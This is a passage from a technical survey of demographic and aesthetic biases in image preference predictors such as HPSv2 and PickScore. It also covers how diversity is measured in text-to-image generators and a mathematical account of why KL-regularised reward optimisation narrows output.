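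Occupations produced the widest gaps between scores for men's and women's faces, especially on CausalFace, where they made up an average of 27.4 of the 30 prompt words with the largest gaps. The gaps followed US employment statistics, with men's faces scoring higher for jobs held mostly by men and women's faces for jobs held mostly by women. The exceptions favoured men, whose faces also scored higher for many jobs held mostly by women. The gaps were smaller on SocialCounterfactuals, where uniforms and surroundings also indicate the job.

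The pattern was different for race, where ImageReward and HPSv2 ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest on average, even when the prompt asked for a "dishonest" person. A generator that exploited the occupational gaps would draw a different stereotype for each job, but one that exploited a constant bonus for White faces would draw White people for every prompt.

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested what happens when something exploits these gaps. They used ReNO, a method that adjusts the starting noise and leaves the generator unchanged. A program calculates which small change to the noise would raise the score, makes that change, and repeats the process 100 times. They applied ReNO to three generators that make an image in a single step.

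Such generators rarely draw a Black woman when the prompt is just "photo of a doctor", so the researchers first searched for starting noises that would produce such images. They tried this for 120 combinations of race, gender and occupation, not always successfully, and then raised the score with the same neutral prompt. After optimisation with either ImageReward or HPSv2, an automatic classifier labelled more than 80 percent of the images that had started with Black subjects as White. Across all non-White subjects, the share relabelled as White was 89.2 percent for HPSv2, 76.1 percent for ImageReward and 36.2 percent for CLIP. Images that started out White nearly always stayed White. Optimisation with ImageReward also changed the label from female to male in more than 39 percent of the images first labelled female.

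The score seems to determine the direction of the change. These starting noises were unusual, so almost any adjustment might have returned the generator to its usual White doctor. But in a second run, when the researchers adjusted the noise to lower the score, non-White subjects tended to remain non-White. The comparison between scorers is less secure because ReNO's default settings weight each score differently.

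When prompts specified the person's gender, optimising for PickScore also raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual, by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

All these percentages depend on automatic classifiers. For race and gender, the researchers took portraits of people who had reported their own race and gender, averaged the CLIP encodings for each of eight groups, and gave each generated image the label of the nearest average. Brighter lighting or smoother skin could move an image closer to a different average without changing how a viewer would describe the person. HPSv2 and PickScore are also built on CLIP, so the classifier may share some of their errors. The published examples include obvious changes in apparent race, but a count by human viewers could differ from 89 percent.

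### Edits that change more than one thing

In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) made only the skin lighter or darker, in seven steps, because no one can change a person's race in a picture without changing anything else. Xu used 54 synthetic faces and 210 real ones, and scored them with PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 and the LAION aesthetic predictor.

On synthetic faces, the LAION predictor seemed to score darker skin much higher. Choosing the highest-scoring of four candidates shifted the selected skin tone about one step darker on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. That shift disappeared on real faces, where the LAION predictor and PickScore both scored roughly the unedited photograph highest, and scores fell whether the skin was lightened or darkened. When Xu applied the same change in lightness to everything except the skin, scores fell by a similar amount, so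 the drop evidently came from the editing.

The edits changed HPSv2's scores by only a few thousandths, so Xu describes it as practically insensitive to them. But these scores appear to be raw similarities. Multiplied by 100, as is usual, the changes are about as large as PickScore's. On real faces, choosing the best of four by HPSv2 made the selected skin tone 4.3 degrees lighter on a standard colour scale. This was the largest shift among the four predictors, though only about a sixth of a Fitzpatrick step. Choosing by PickScore made the selected skin tone 3.2 degrees darker.

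Skin lightness is only one part of how people perceive race, and Xu says the results neither confirm nor refute those of Abdel Magid and colleagues. Xu's results do show that an audit based only on synthetic faces can misjudge the size and even the direction of a bias. This is a serious problem for measuring how a predictor treats photographs of real people. It is less serious for predicting what will happen to a generator, because a generator's images are synthetic and any quirks in how it draws dark or light skin will affect their scores.

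### Attractive faces

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) began by having 47 participants each rank 20 sets of four faces. Participants believed that every face was AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs of celebrities. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "aesthetic preference". Afterward, they all rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

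The main test compared the two real photographs in each set, which should have been about equally realistic. Participants tended to rank the one they found more attractive higher for both fidelity (p = 0.0018) and aesthetics (p = 0.0006). But they rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so some may have rated a face as attractive because they had already ranked it first.

Mannering and colleagues then used these rankings to simulate a leaderboard with Elo ratings, the chess system in which the winner of each match takes points from the loser. They matched less attractive real faces (average rating 34) against more attractive generated ones (average 68). Over 10,000 simulations, the generated faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead, which corresponds to winning roughly 67 percent of matches. When the real faces were the more attractive ones, they led by only 12 Elo points, or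 about 52 percent of matches, but the gap in attractiveness was also smaller, at 10 points instead of 34. The researchers built both contests to expose a weakness and did not estimate how much attractiveness distorts any existing leaderboard.

They also tested whether preference predictors share the bias. Starting from 100 celebrity photographs, they used an editing network to strengthen or weaken each of 40 labelled attributes, such as "young", "chubby" or "attractive", by four random amounts. This produced 16,000 images, which the predictors scored with the caption "a photo of a face". HPSv2.1 in the table is an updated version of HPSv2.

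| Predictor | Correlation with the "attractive" edit | Strongest other attribute |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby (−0.58) |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Young (0.56) |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval face (0.47) |
| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose (0.49) |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |

For the first four predictors, no attribute correlated more strongly with the score than attractiveness. Attractiveness was not among the top five attributes for either CLIP or the LAION aesthetic predictor, so the bias probably comes from training on people's choices. More descriptive captions, written by a language model, generally weakened the correlation but eliminated it only for ImageReward.

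The "attractive" edit probably changes several things, because the editing network learned from labels that overlap with youth and makeup. It may also produce cleaner images in one direction than in the other, the problem Xu found. Mannering and colleagues therefore scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, the only one of the five trained partly on real images. On two collections of faces that people had rated for beauty, its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with the ratings, so attractiveness explains about 12 percent of the variation in scores. That is considerably less than the results from edited images suggest, but still more than one would want in a measure of image quality.

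Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise HPSv2.1 scores, and a small face generator to raise PickScore, made the generated faces more attractive on average, as judged by a network trained on people's ratings. The faces also became younger and more often female, and the small generator often turned non-White faces White. Attractiveness also varied less, partly because many faces were approaching the top of the scale.

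Raising the score could also override the prompt. Given "a photo of an unattractive face", the generator PixArt-α initially produced faces with an average attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of ReNO with HPSv2.1, the average was 0.87. The effect was much smaller on SDXL-Turbo, where the average rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

To reduce the bias, they adjusted each score by a multiple of the face's predicted attractiveness, chosen so that the new score carried little information about attractiveness but stayed close to the old one. They fitted the adjustment on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested it on 9,000 more. The correlations fell from between 0.07 and 0.35 to between −0.01 and 0.11. The correction is easy to apply and useful for comparing models, but it addresses only one known bias. The researchers also did not train a generator on the adjusted score,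 which might have other weaknesses that a generator could exploit.

### Images meant to be ugly, bleak or abstract

Sometimes a user wants a picture that most people would dislike. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested such requests in *Position*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. For each of 300 ordinary photo captions, they selected two to four of 12 aesthetic qualities, such as lighting, colour, detail and emotion. A language model then rewrote the caption as a prompt for an image at the bad end of each selected quality, using descriptions from an existing guide for human raters. The resulting prompts specified features such as heavy blur, clashing colours, warped shapes or a sense of dread.

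Ten generators each made one image from the original caption and one from the altered prompt. Guo and colleagues used another model, which agreed well with human raters, to pick the image that better fitted the altered prompt. They then gave that prompt and both images to seven scorers and recorded how often each scorer rated the better-fitting image higher.

| Scorer | Better-fitting image scored higher |
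|---|---|
| BLIP, untuned | 96.5% |
| CLIP, untuned | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

HPSv3, the most accurate of these predictors on ordinary choices, did worse than chance. In one example, it gave 11.56 to a clean picture that ignored the prompt and 0.17 to the dark, noisy picture the prompt described. The prompts can't have been too difficult to understand, because CLIP and BLIP, the networks underlying the older predictors, did well on them. But the predictors vary widely, and PickScore's result was almost the same as that of GPT-5 (85.3 percent), which the researchers used as an outside check. Learning from people's choices therefore does not inevitably produce a strong penalty for ugliness.

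A test with faces gave similar results. The researchers generated happy faces and edited them to look sad, angry or afraid. When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face higher than the happy one only 19 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for HPSv2 and 96 percent for BLIP.

Another test used 2,928 photographs that were deliberately blurred, grainy, badly exposed or otherwise unconventional, each paired with a generated clean image of the same subject. Even when the prompt described the unconventional style, HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, below the scores of most modern image generators on HPSv3's leaderboard, and Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23.

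Generators trained on these scores had similar problems. DanceFlux is a version of FLUX trained to raise HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. Its image for the altered prompt fitted that prompt no better than its ordinary image did about 64 percent of the time. It drew happy faces on request but usually failed to draw angry ones, which the original FLUX managed more often. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore followed the altered prompts about as often as the original model did, although its images scored higher on HPSv3. This is consistent with PickScore's better result in the table.

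Guo and colleagues accept that the predictors find images that most people like, as their developers claim, but object to applying that standard to everyone. They regard an image generator as a tool, like photo-editing software, that should carry out its user's intentions. In their view, it may produce conventionally attractive images by default, but a user's request for something ugly should take priority. Otherwise users learn to want what the model will make, which Guo and colleagues call "reversed alignment". In their conference poster, they propose letting users control how strongly the preference applies.

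The paper argues that blurry or distorted pictures aren't necessarily bad, because blur and gloom are established artistic techniques. It also argues that a model can please the majority without refusing everyone else, since Google's Nano Banana can make both polished and deliberately ugly images. The second argument is convincing where the user has stated a preference, but it applies much less to a prompt like "a kitchen", which contains no explicit request to override.

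### Whether the predictors only report what people like

The patterns found in all these audits partly reflect human taste. Mannering and colleagues' participants favoured attractive faces. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found that the human choices behind HPSv2 and PickScore strongly favoured White people and also showed gender preferences. But it also found that the predictors trained on those choices amplified the imbalance rather than just reproducing it.

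Preference predictors also disagree with one another, which they should not do if they all measure the same human taste. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, compared nine predictors by using each to pick the best and worst images for training models that fill in missing parts of a picture. HPSv2 gave higher scores to bright, intricate, vividly coloured images, while PickScore tended to do the opposite. In one experiment, training on PickScore's selections reduced the model's average HPSv2 score from 27.51 to 27.32. Yuan and colleagues attribute these opposite tendencies to differences in the predictors' training data.

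The wording of the question also affects what people choose. In Mannering and colleagues' study, attractiveness influenced rankings more when participants judged "aesthetic preference" than when they judged "image fidelity/quality" (p = 0.028). But asking about fidelity appears to remove only a little of the bias. In the simulated leaderboard, the attractive generated faces led by 131 points under the aesthetic instruction and 117 under the fidelity instruction, equivalent to winning roughly 68 and 66 percent of matches.

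Larger differences in instructions may have larger effects. ImageReward, whose annotators rated fidelity before ranking images, has the weakest attractiveness bias of the five predictors. HPSv2's rules sometimes prioritize an image's looks over its match to the prompt, which may help explain why HPSv2.1 scored the requested ugly image higher only 57 percent of the time. PickScore, whose users chose freely, did so 85 percent of the time. These comparisons are only suggestive, since the datasets also differ in their images and annotators. An experiment could isolate the effect of the wording by giving people the same images with different instructions, then training a predictor on each set of answers.

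### From a biased score to a narrower generator

A biased score affects a generator's images only when someone uses the score to select or change them. If developers use HPSv3 only to compare finished models, they may rank the models wrongly, but each model will still draw the same range of faces. If they optimise the score, they can't predict from an audit how far the images will move, because that depends on the generator, the training method and when training stops. The average can also shift without reducing variety, for example if every face became five years younger.

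A biased score can narrow a generator before any reward training if developers use it to filter the training data. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) studied the LAION aesthetic predictor, which developers used to choose training images for early versions of Stable Diffusion. About 1.2 billion images scored at least 4.5, but only about 625,000 reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. Images whose captions mentioned women passed the higher threshold more often than chance would predict, and images whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people passed it less often.

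Taylor and colleagues then applied the predictor to art. Of 170 pictures by Antoine Blanchard, a painter of Paris street scenes, 168 scored at least 6.5. Only one of 762 works by Picasso did, and none of 4,968 abstract paintings. The ratings used to train the predictor came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. Training a generator only on images above that threshold would exclude almost all abstract art, even if its later training were neutral. Developers now disclose less about their training data, so it is hard to tell how many current models inherited this filter.

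## Ways of measuring diversity, and their faults

Preference predictors score images one at a time, so researchers measure diversity separately, on sets of images. They average the distances between images, compute an effective number of distinct images, compare the set with real pictures, count attributes such as colour or age, or ask people to judge the set's diversity. These methods often disagree, because a set can vary in one respect and not in another. For example, eight portraits might show eight different people, all in the same lighting.

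### Average distance between images

The simplest measure takes every pair of images in a set, computes how different the two are, and averages the results. For $n$ images and a distance $d$, the mean pairwise distance is

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

Comparing pixels works badly because moving a dog slightly to the left changes thousands of pixels but hardly changes the picture. Most researchers therefore use perceptual features, which are a trained neural network's responses to an image. LPIPS compares these responses position by position, so it picks up differences in texture, colour and layout. DreamSim turns each image into a list of numbers, using a network fine-tuned on people's judgements of which images look alike. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, used both to check whether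 reward training had made a generator's images more alike.

The method needs no real images or labels, but the published figures are easy to misread. Kang and colleagues report the LPIPS distance, where a larger number means more variety, but *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) reports 1 minus LPIPS, which reverses the scale. For DreamSim, Kang and colleagues use the cosine distance, while *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) uses the squared distance. If the features have length 1, the squared distance is twice the cosine distance for the same images.

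Average dissimilarity can also be high when a set contains copies. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) compared programs that generate molecules, for which average dissimilarity is the standard measure of diversity. By that measure, one program ranked among the most varied even though its output contained clusters of identical molecules, because most pairs of molecules came from different clusters and kept the average high.

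### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng's own measure is an effective number of distinct items. They took the idea from ecology, where a forest with ten equally common species has an effective number of ten, and a forest where one of the ten dominates has a lower one. To compute the Vendi score, a program fills an $n \times n$ table $K$ with the similarity of every pair of images, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. It then finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$, which are never negative and always add up to 1, like the shares of species in a forest. The score is

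$$V = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

Suppose a generator makes four images for the prompt "a kitchen" and a preference predictor gives each one 0.30. If all four are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so the Vendi score is 1. If they form two pairs of copies, two eigenvalues are ½ and the score is 2. If all four are unrelated, each eigenvalue is ¼ and the score is 4. The table includes two more cases in between, and the distance between two images is 1 minus their similarity.

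| The four images | Mean preference score | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |
| Three copies and one unrelated image | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Two pairs of copies | 0.30 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Every pair half-similar | 0.30 | 0.50 | 2.93 |
| All unrelated | 0.30 | 1 | 4 |

The preference score is the same in every row. The mean distance can't distinguish three copies of one image plus a different image from four images that all differ somewhat, though most users would much prefer the second set. The Vendi scores for these two sets are far apart.

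A Vendi score is a literal count of distinct images only when the similarities between them are close to 0 or 1. Images made from one prompt usually have a lot in common, so four clearly different kitchens could have similarities of 0.8 with one another, which would give them a score of only 1.8.

### Comparison with real images

Recall and coverage measure how much of the range of real images a generator reproduces, whereas FID mixes quality and diversity in one number. To compute recall, place the real and generated images in a feature space and draw a ball around each generated image, just wide enough to reach its $k$-th nearest generated neighbour. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball. Coverage uses balls around the real images instead, and is the share of those balls that contain at least one generated image.

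*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) proposed coverage because recall could fail to recognise two identical distributions as a match, and because outliers distorted it. Recall is computed with a ball around each generated image, and a stray image far from the others gets a very large ball that may contain many real images.

A generator can have high recall and still produce repetitive images. Friedman and Dieng compared three generators of cat pictures, and the one with the highest recall (0.52) had the lowest Vendi score (13.09, against 15.12 for the real photographs). They suggest that it may have covered about half the range of real cats while also producing many near-duplicates.

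These measures are hard to apply to text-to-image models because they need a suitable collection of real images for every subject. Researchers can assemble one for ordinary subjects such as kitchens, but not for imaginary ones such as an astronaut riding a snail.

*All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) applied six diversity measures of this family to 14 artificial tests built with known answers. Probabilistic recall, a later variant, behaved correctly in 7 of the 14, and ordinary recall and coverage in 5 each. All six failed to detect a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical. Every measure's scores also changed with the number of samples, in many cases even at around 10,000.

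The tests most relevant to reward training removed nine of ten clusters from the generated data. Recall responded correctly when the clusters were removed one at a time, but not when all nine gradually became rarer together, probably because recall draws wide balls around the few samples left in each cluster, and these still cover it. Coverage and probabilistic recall passed both tests. Training on a preference score would probably make many modes rarer at once, so recall could stay high well after users had stopped seeing those modes.

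Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of these measures can establish whether a model is good in absolute terms, and that even using them to rank models requires care. They defend testing on artificial data, which critics might call unrealistic, on the grounds that a measure that fails on simple data is unlikely to work on complicated data. Some of the tests may be irrelevant or badly designed, but they argue that there are too many failures for this to explain them all. They accept that an imperfect measure can still be useful if its users know where it fails.

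The last objection is the strongest one for images. Two of the tests were meant only for tables of data, and the pass marks do not separate small errors from large ones. The title is also broader than the tests support, because they did not include the Vendi score or mean pairwise distance.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested the Vendi score and mean pairwise distance along with 19 other measures. They separated diversity into variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly items are spread across them) and disparity (how different the kinds are), then built series of datasets in which only one of the three changed. No measure responded to one component alone. The Vendi score consistently beat mean pairwise distance, which they advise against using. Their data were Wikipedia sentences and simulated points in sets of 10,000, so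 the ranking may not hold for eight pictures of a kitchen. However, mean pairwise distance showed the same weakness as in the four-image example.

### Defaults under vague prompts

All the measures so far reduce a set of images to one number that doesn't show what varies. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) names the attributes in advance and tests separately what a model draws by default and what it can draw on request. The benchmark covers 30 everyday objects, such as tables, birds and aeroplanes, and 494 attributes. It has 930 vague prompts, such as "A table in a living room", and 14,641 explicit ones that add an attribute, such as "A metal table in a living room".

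A vision-language model estimates the probability that each image shows, for example, a metal table. The score $S$ for an attribute is its average probability across the images minus the average for the other attributes of the same type. The Does-It score is 1 minus the average absolute value of $S$ under vague prompts, so it is high when no attribute dominates. The Can-It score is the average of $S$ for the requested attribute under explicit prompts.

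Suppose the possible materials are wood, glass and metal, and the vision-language model is always right. If every table is wooden, $S$ is 1 for wood and −0.5 for each of the others, which gives a Does-It score of 0.33. If each material appears in a third of the images, every $S$ is 0 and the Does-It score is 1. But every $S$ would also be 0 if the images contained no tables, so a high Does-It score means little unless the images show the right object.

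The Does-It and Can-It scores can move in opposite directions. When Teotia and colleagues raised one model's guidance setting from 2 to 7.5, its Does-It score fell from 0.839 to 0.802, while its Can-It score rose from 0.261 to 0.315. That fall is larger than the gap between the most and least varied of the four models they compared (0.815 and 0.785), so the choice of guidance could reverse a ranking. The detailed scores also show failures that would be lost in an average. For example, all the models mostly drew passenger aeroplanes by default, though some could draw military ones when asked.

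### Variety of people, and when it is wrong

Teotia and colleagues left people out of their benchmark. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) presents DivBench, which tests only images of people and penalises too much variety as well as too little. The paper was a response to Gemini's images of racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers, which led Google to suspend Gemini's image generation in February 2024.

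DivBench has 60 entries. Twenty, such as "farmer" and "CEO", leave gender and race open, 20 imply a gender, such as "pope", and 20 imply a race, such as "samurai". A vision-language model labels the people in 100 images per entry. Precision is the share of the distinct labels found that are correct for the entry, and recall (not the same measure as the recall above) is the share of the possible correct labels that were found. If every CEO is a man, precision for gender is 1 and recall is ½. If the images of popes show both men and women, precision is ½ and recall is 1. Most of the models tested had high precision but low recall. Adobe's Firefly had the highest recall, but it also most often changed attributes that the prompt had fixed.

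As Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge, DivBench is small and its categories are crude, with only two genders and four races. But it is designed to catch inappropriate variety, such as a female pope, which no distance measure can detect because such an image makes the set more varied.

### DivGenBench

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivGenBench, a benchmark for detecting when models lose the variety requested in prompts. Its 3,200 prompts are divided equally among identity, style, layout and tone, and each dimension is scored separately. Nearly all the prompts specify what the image should show, such as an elderly South Asian woman with arched eyebrows, a painting in Rococo style, three boats on a white background or a dimly lit scene.

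| Score | What a program computes | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Identity Divergence Score (IDS) | Average similarity between all pairs of generated faces, using a face-recognition network | Lower |
| Artistic Style Coverage (ASC) | How many real paintings are the closest match in style to some generated image, relative to the same figure for a held-out set of real paintings | Higher |
| Spatial Dispersion Index (SDI) | 1 minus the average overlap between object positions in images from the same prompt | Higher |
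| Photographic Variance Score (PVS) | Sum of the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across images | Higher |

IDS is easy to misread because its name suggests that higher is better. ASC also uses an estimate of how many paintings an unlimited number of generated images would match, so that the result depends less on sample size. An ASC of 1 would mean that the generated images covered as wide a range of styles as real paintings.

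IDS, ASC and PVS pool images from different prompts, so they measure the variety that the prompts ask for. SDI compares images made from one prompt with different seeds and measures how much their layout varies. A model could therefore improve on SDI and get worse on the other three.

None of the four scores measures whether an image matches its own prompt. A generator that produced a random face, style and brightness each time, regardless of the prompt, would do well on IDS, ASC and PVS. Mistakes can even raise SDI. If one image shows the three boats requested and another shows five, SDI is calculated by dividing the total overlap by five, so the two layouts count as only 60 percent similar even if three boats coincide exactly. A fall in these scores after training is good evidence that different requests now produce more similar images, but a rise is harder to interpret without a separate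 test of how well the images follow their prompts.

### Human ratings

People find diversity hard to judge unless they know which kind to look for. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, showed raters two sets of images and asked which was more diverse, using examples with known answers. When the question named no attribute, raters were right 30 percent of the time for sets of four images and 27 percent for sets of eight, no better than guessing. Naming the attribute, such as the material of the chairs, raised accuracy to 82.5 and 53.3 percent, respectively. Asking raters to count the different materials before answering raised accuracy for sets of eight to 77.9 percent.

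Albuquerque and colleagues then used the counting method to compare five generators, collecting 24,591 judgements on 86 pairs of object and attribute. Raters agreed closely with one another. The method is a good way to find out whether people can see a difference in a particular attribute, but it doesn't measure overall diversity. Judgements about the colour of apples, for example, don't show how varied their arrangement is.

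The same judgements can be used to check the Vendi score. When raters saw a difference between two sets, the set they judged more diverse also had the higher Vendi score about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. In the quarter of comparisons where the raters' counts differed by more than four, agreement rose to about 80 percent. A small change in the Vendi score is therefore weak evidence that users would notice a difference, though a large fall is worth taking seriously.

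### The choice of features

The Vendi score and mean pairwise distance depend on the network used to represent the images. In Albuquerque and colleagues' study, Inception features worked well on images from real generators, where low diversity usually meant near-copies, but badly on test cases where the background changed and the animal stayed the same. *GeoDiv* (2026) found that the Vendi score correlated moderately with variety in the main object, but only weakly with variety in the background or in how wealthy and well maintained a scene looked. A generator could therefore show every house in a similar wealthy suburb with little effect on its score.

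One solution is to choose features for a particular attribute. *T-DIG* (2026) computes a Vendi score from similarities that depend on a named aspect, such as lighting or pose. Another is to compare descriptions of the images. *ACVA-Bench* (2026), which tests pictures of abstract concepts, has a vision-language model describe the visual metaphor in each image, then measures how much the descriptions differ. It uses the term "pseudo-diversity" for sets in which colours and textures change but the metaphor doesn't. Both methods add another model that can make mistakes.

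### How many images

The Vendi score can't exceed the number of images in the set, and that number varies widely between studies. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) uses 8 images per prompt, *Beyond the Dirac Delta* uses 40, and *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) uses 128 or 256 per score. A score of 6 would be close to the maximum for 8 images but very low for 128 or 256.

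Small sets of images also miss some of a model's modes. If a model has ten equally likely compositions for a prompt, a set of 8 images will contain 5.7 of them on average, and a set of 40 will contain 9.9. Eight images are enough to detect severe collapse and are closer to the number a user sees, but they can't show whether rare compositions have disappeared.

### Noise and missed prompts

Friedman and Dieng point out that random noise can score very high on the Vendi score, and they recommend reporting a measure of quality beside it. Images that ignore the prompt can also raise a diversity score, though this is less obvious. Suppose a model responds to "a cat on a sofa" with two images of a cat on a sofa, one of an empty sofa and one of a dog. Training that corrects the last two images makes the set less varied, so the diversity score falls even though the model has improved.

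*ACVA-Bench* measures diversity among images that pass a check against the prompt, and also reports the unfiltered result. The filter can introduce bias, since a model that rarely passes leaves only a few images to compare. The level of detail in the prompts also affects measured diversity. *Composing People Together* (2026), a study of scenes with several people, leaves its most detailed prompts out of one of its diversity tests because they leave little room for variation.

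### No agreed amount of variety

Even a perfect measure of diversity would not settle how much variety a model should produce. Albuquerque and colleagues define a perfectly diverse set as one in which every possible value of every attribute appears at least once. The Does-It score is highest when all the values are equally common, so a model would score best by drawing as many military aeroplanes as passenger ones. Recall and coverage take the proportions in a collection of real images as the target, including any bias in that collection. Teotia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the balance of attributes in one model's training images and in its output, so by the standard of its training data the model did fairly well, even when it repeatedly drew wooden tables.

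### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Suitable measures | What to check as well |
|---|---|---|
| Does a new seed give a new picture? | Vendi score or mean pairwise distance for one prompt; SDI for layout | Match to the prompt, guidance, features, number of images |
| Does a vague prompt produce a range of types? | Does-It score and other attribute counts | Whether the requested object appears |
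| Does the model supply the variety that prompts request? | Can-It score; IDS, ASC and PVS | Whether each image matches its own prompt |
| Does the output cover the range of real images? | Coverage or probabilistic recall | The choice of real images and the size of both sets |
| Does the model vary people where the prompt allows it, and only there? | DivBench | Errors in labelling race and gender |
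| Would people see the difference? | Human comparison of sets on a named attribute | Whether other attributes changed |

Many of these faults matter less when researchers compare one model before and after training, with the same prompts, guidance, features and number of images, because biases in the features then affect both sets of images in much the same way. The direction of a large change is usually trustworthy if the images still follow their prompts, but its size is not. For example, a 20 percent fall in DreamSim distance does not mean that the images look 20 percent less varied to users.

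## Mathematical analysis of why maximising a score narrows the output

Diversity measures can show that a generator's images have become more alike, but not why. The training objective is part of the reason. When developers train a generator to maximise its average score, the best solution is usually to produce a narrow range of images. A short calculation shows how narrow that range is.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

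Consider a single prompt. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the starting model produces image $x$, $q(x)$ the probability after training, and $r(x)$ the image's score. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, training tries to maximise

$$J(q) = \sum_x q(x)\,r(x) - \beta \sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The first sum is the average score of the trained model's images. The second is the KL divergence of the trained model from the starting model, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. To find the best $q$, define

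$$q^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives $r(x) = \beta \ln\big(q^*(x)/p(x)\big) + \beta \ln Z$, and substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(q) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $q$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so $J$ is largest when $q = q^*$. The best trained model produces each image with its old probability times $e^{r(x)/\beta}$, rescaled. For any two images $a$ and $b$, the ratio of their probabilities is

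$$\frac{q^*(a)}{q^*(b)} = \frac{p(a)}{p(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Adding the same number to every score changes nothing here, but multiplying the scores by 100, as HPSv2's developers do, has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 100. A value of $\beta$ therefore means little without the scale of the scores.

The formula is exact if training can move probability freely between images. Flow-GRPO applies its penalty to each denoising step and can't change the starting noise, so the formula is an approximation for image generators.

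### Three kinds of kitchen

Suppose a model produces three modes for the prompt "a kitchen": a kitchen with a marble island, a farmhouse kitchen and a galley. The predictor scores them 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28. The table applies the formula at three penalty weights. The last column is the exponential of the entropy of the shares, the same effective number that the Vendi score uses.

| | Marble (0.30) | Farmhouse (0.29) | Galley (0.28) | Mean score | Effective number of modes |
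|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.293 | 2.8 |
| β = 0.1 | 53% | 29% | 18% | 0.294 | 2.7 |
| β = 0.01 | 78% | 17% | 4% | 0.297 | 1.9 |
| β = 0.002 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.002% | 0.300 | 1.0 |

At the weakest penalty, the model loses nearly all its variety while the mean score rises by 0.007. If the scores are raw similarities like HPSv2's, a gap of 0.01 predicts that about 27 percent of people would choose the farmhouse over the marble island, but the model produces the farmhouse in only one image out of 250.

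The penalty fails to prevent this because dropping modes adds little KL divergence. If the model moves all its output to a mode that already had half of it, the divergence is $\ln(1/0.5) = 0.69$. This collapse raises the score by 0.007 and adds a penalty of $0.69\beta$, so its penalised score is higher than the starting model's whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.01. A KL penalty is much better at stopping a model from producing images it almost never produced before.

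The strength of the penalty, $\beta$, also determines how closely the output reflects divided tastes. In the earlier living-room example, 60 of 100 people preferred the modern style to the rustic one, which gave a score gap of $\ln 1.5$. If the starting model draws both styles equally often, $\beta = 1$ produces them 60 and 40 percent of the time, matching people's choices. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of a modern room rise from 1.5 to $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so about 98 percent of the rooms are modern.

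*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, since $e^{r/\beta}$ is never zero and every option keeps some probability. This is strictly true, but at $\beta = 0.002$ the galley kitchen appears about once in 55,000 images, so someone who looks at four will almost certainly not see it.

### Whether the objective itself causes collapse

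GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that lost diversity is often the correct solution to the problem developers set. A weak penalty (small $\beta$) turns a small difference in score into an enormous difference in probability. With a score gap of 0.1 and $\beta = 0.001$, a value they describe as common, the better output becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as one that was equally likely in the starting model. If two outputs have the same score, the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the starting model, so the rarer one remains rarer whatever the value of $\beta$.

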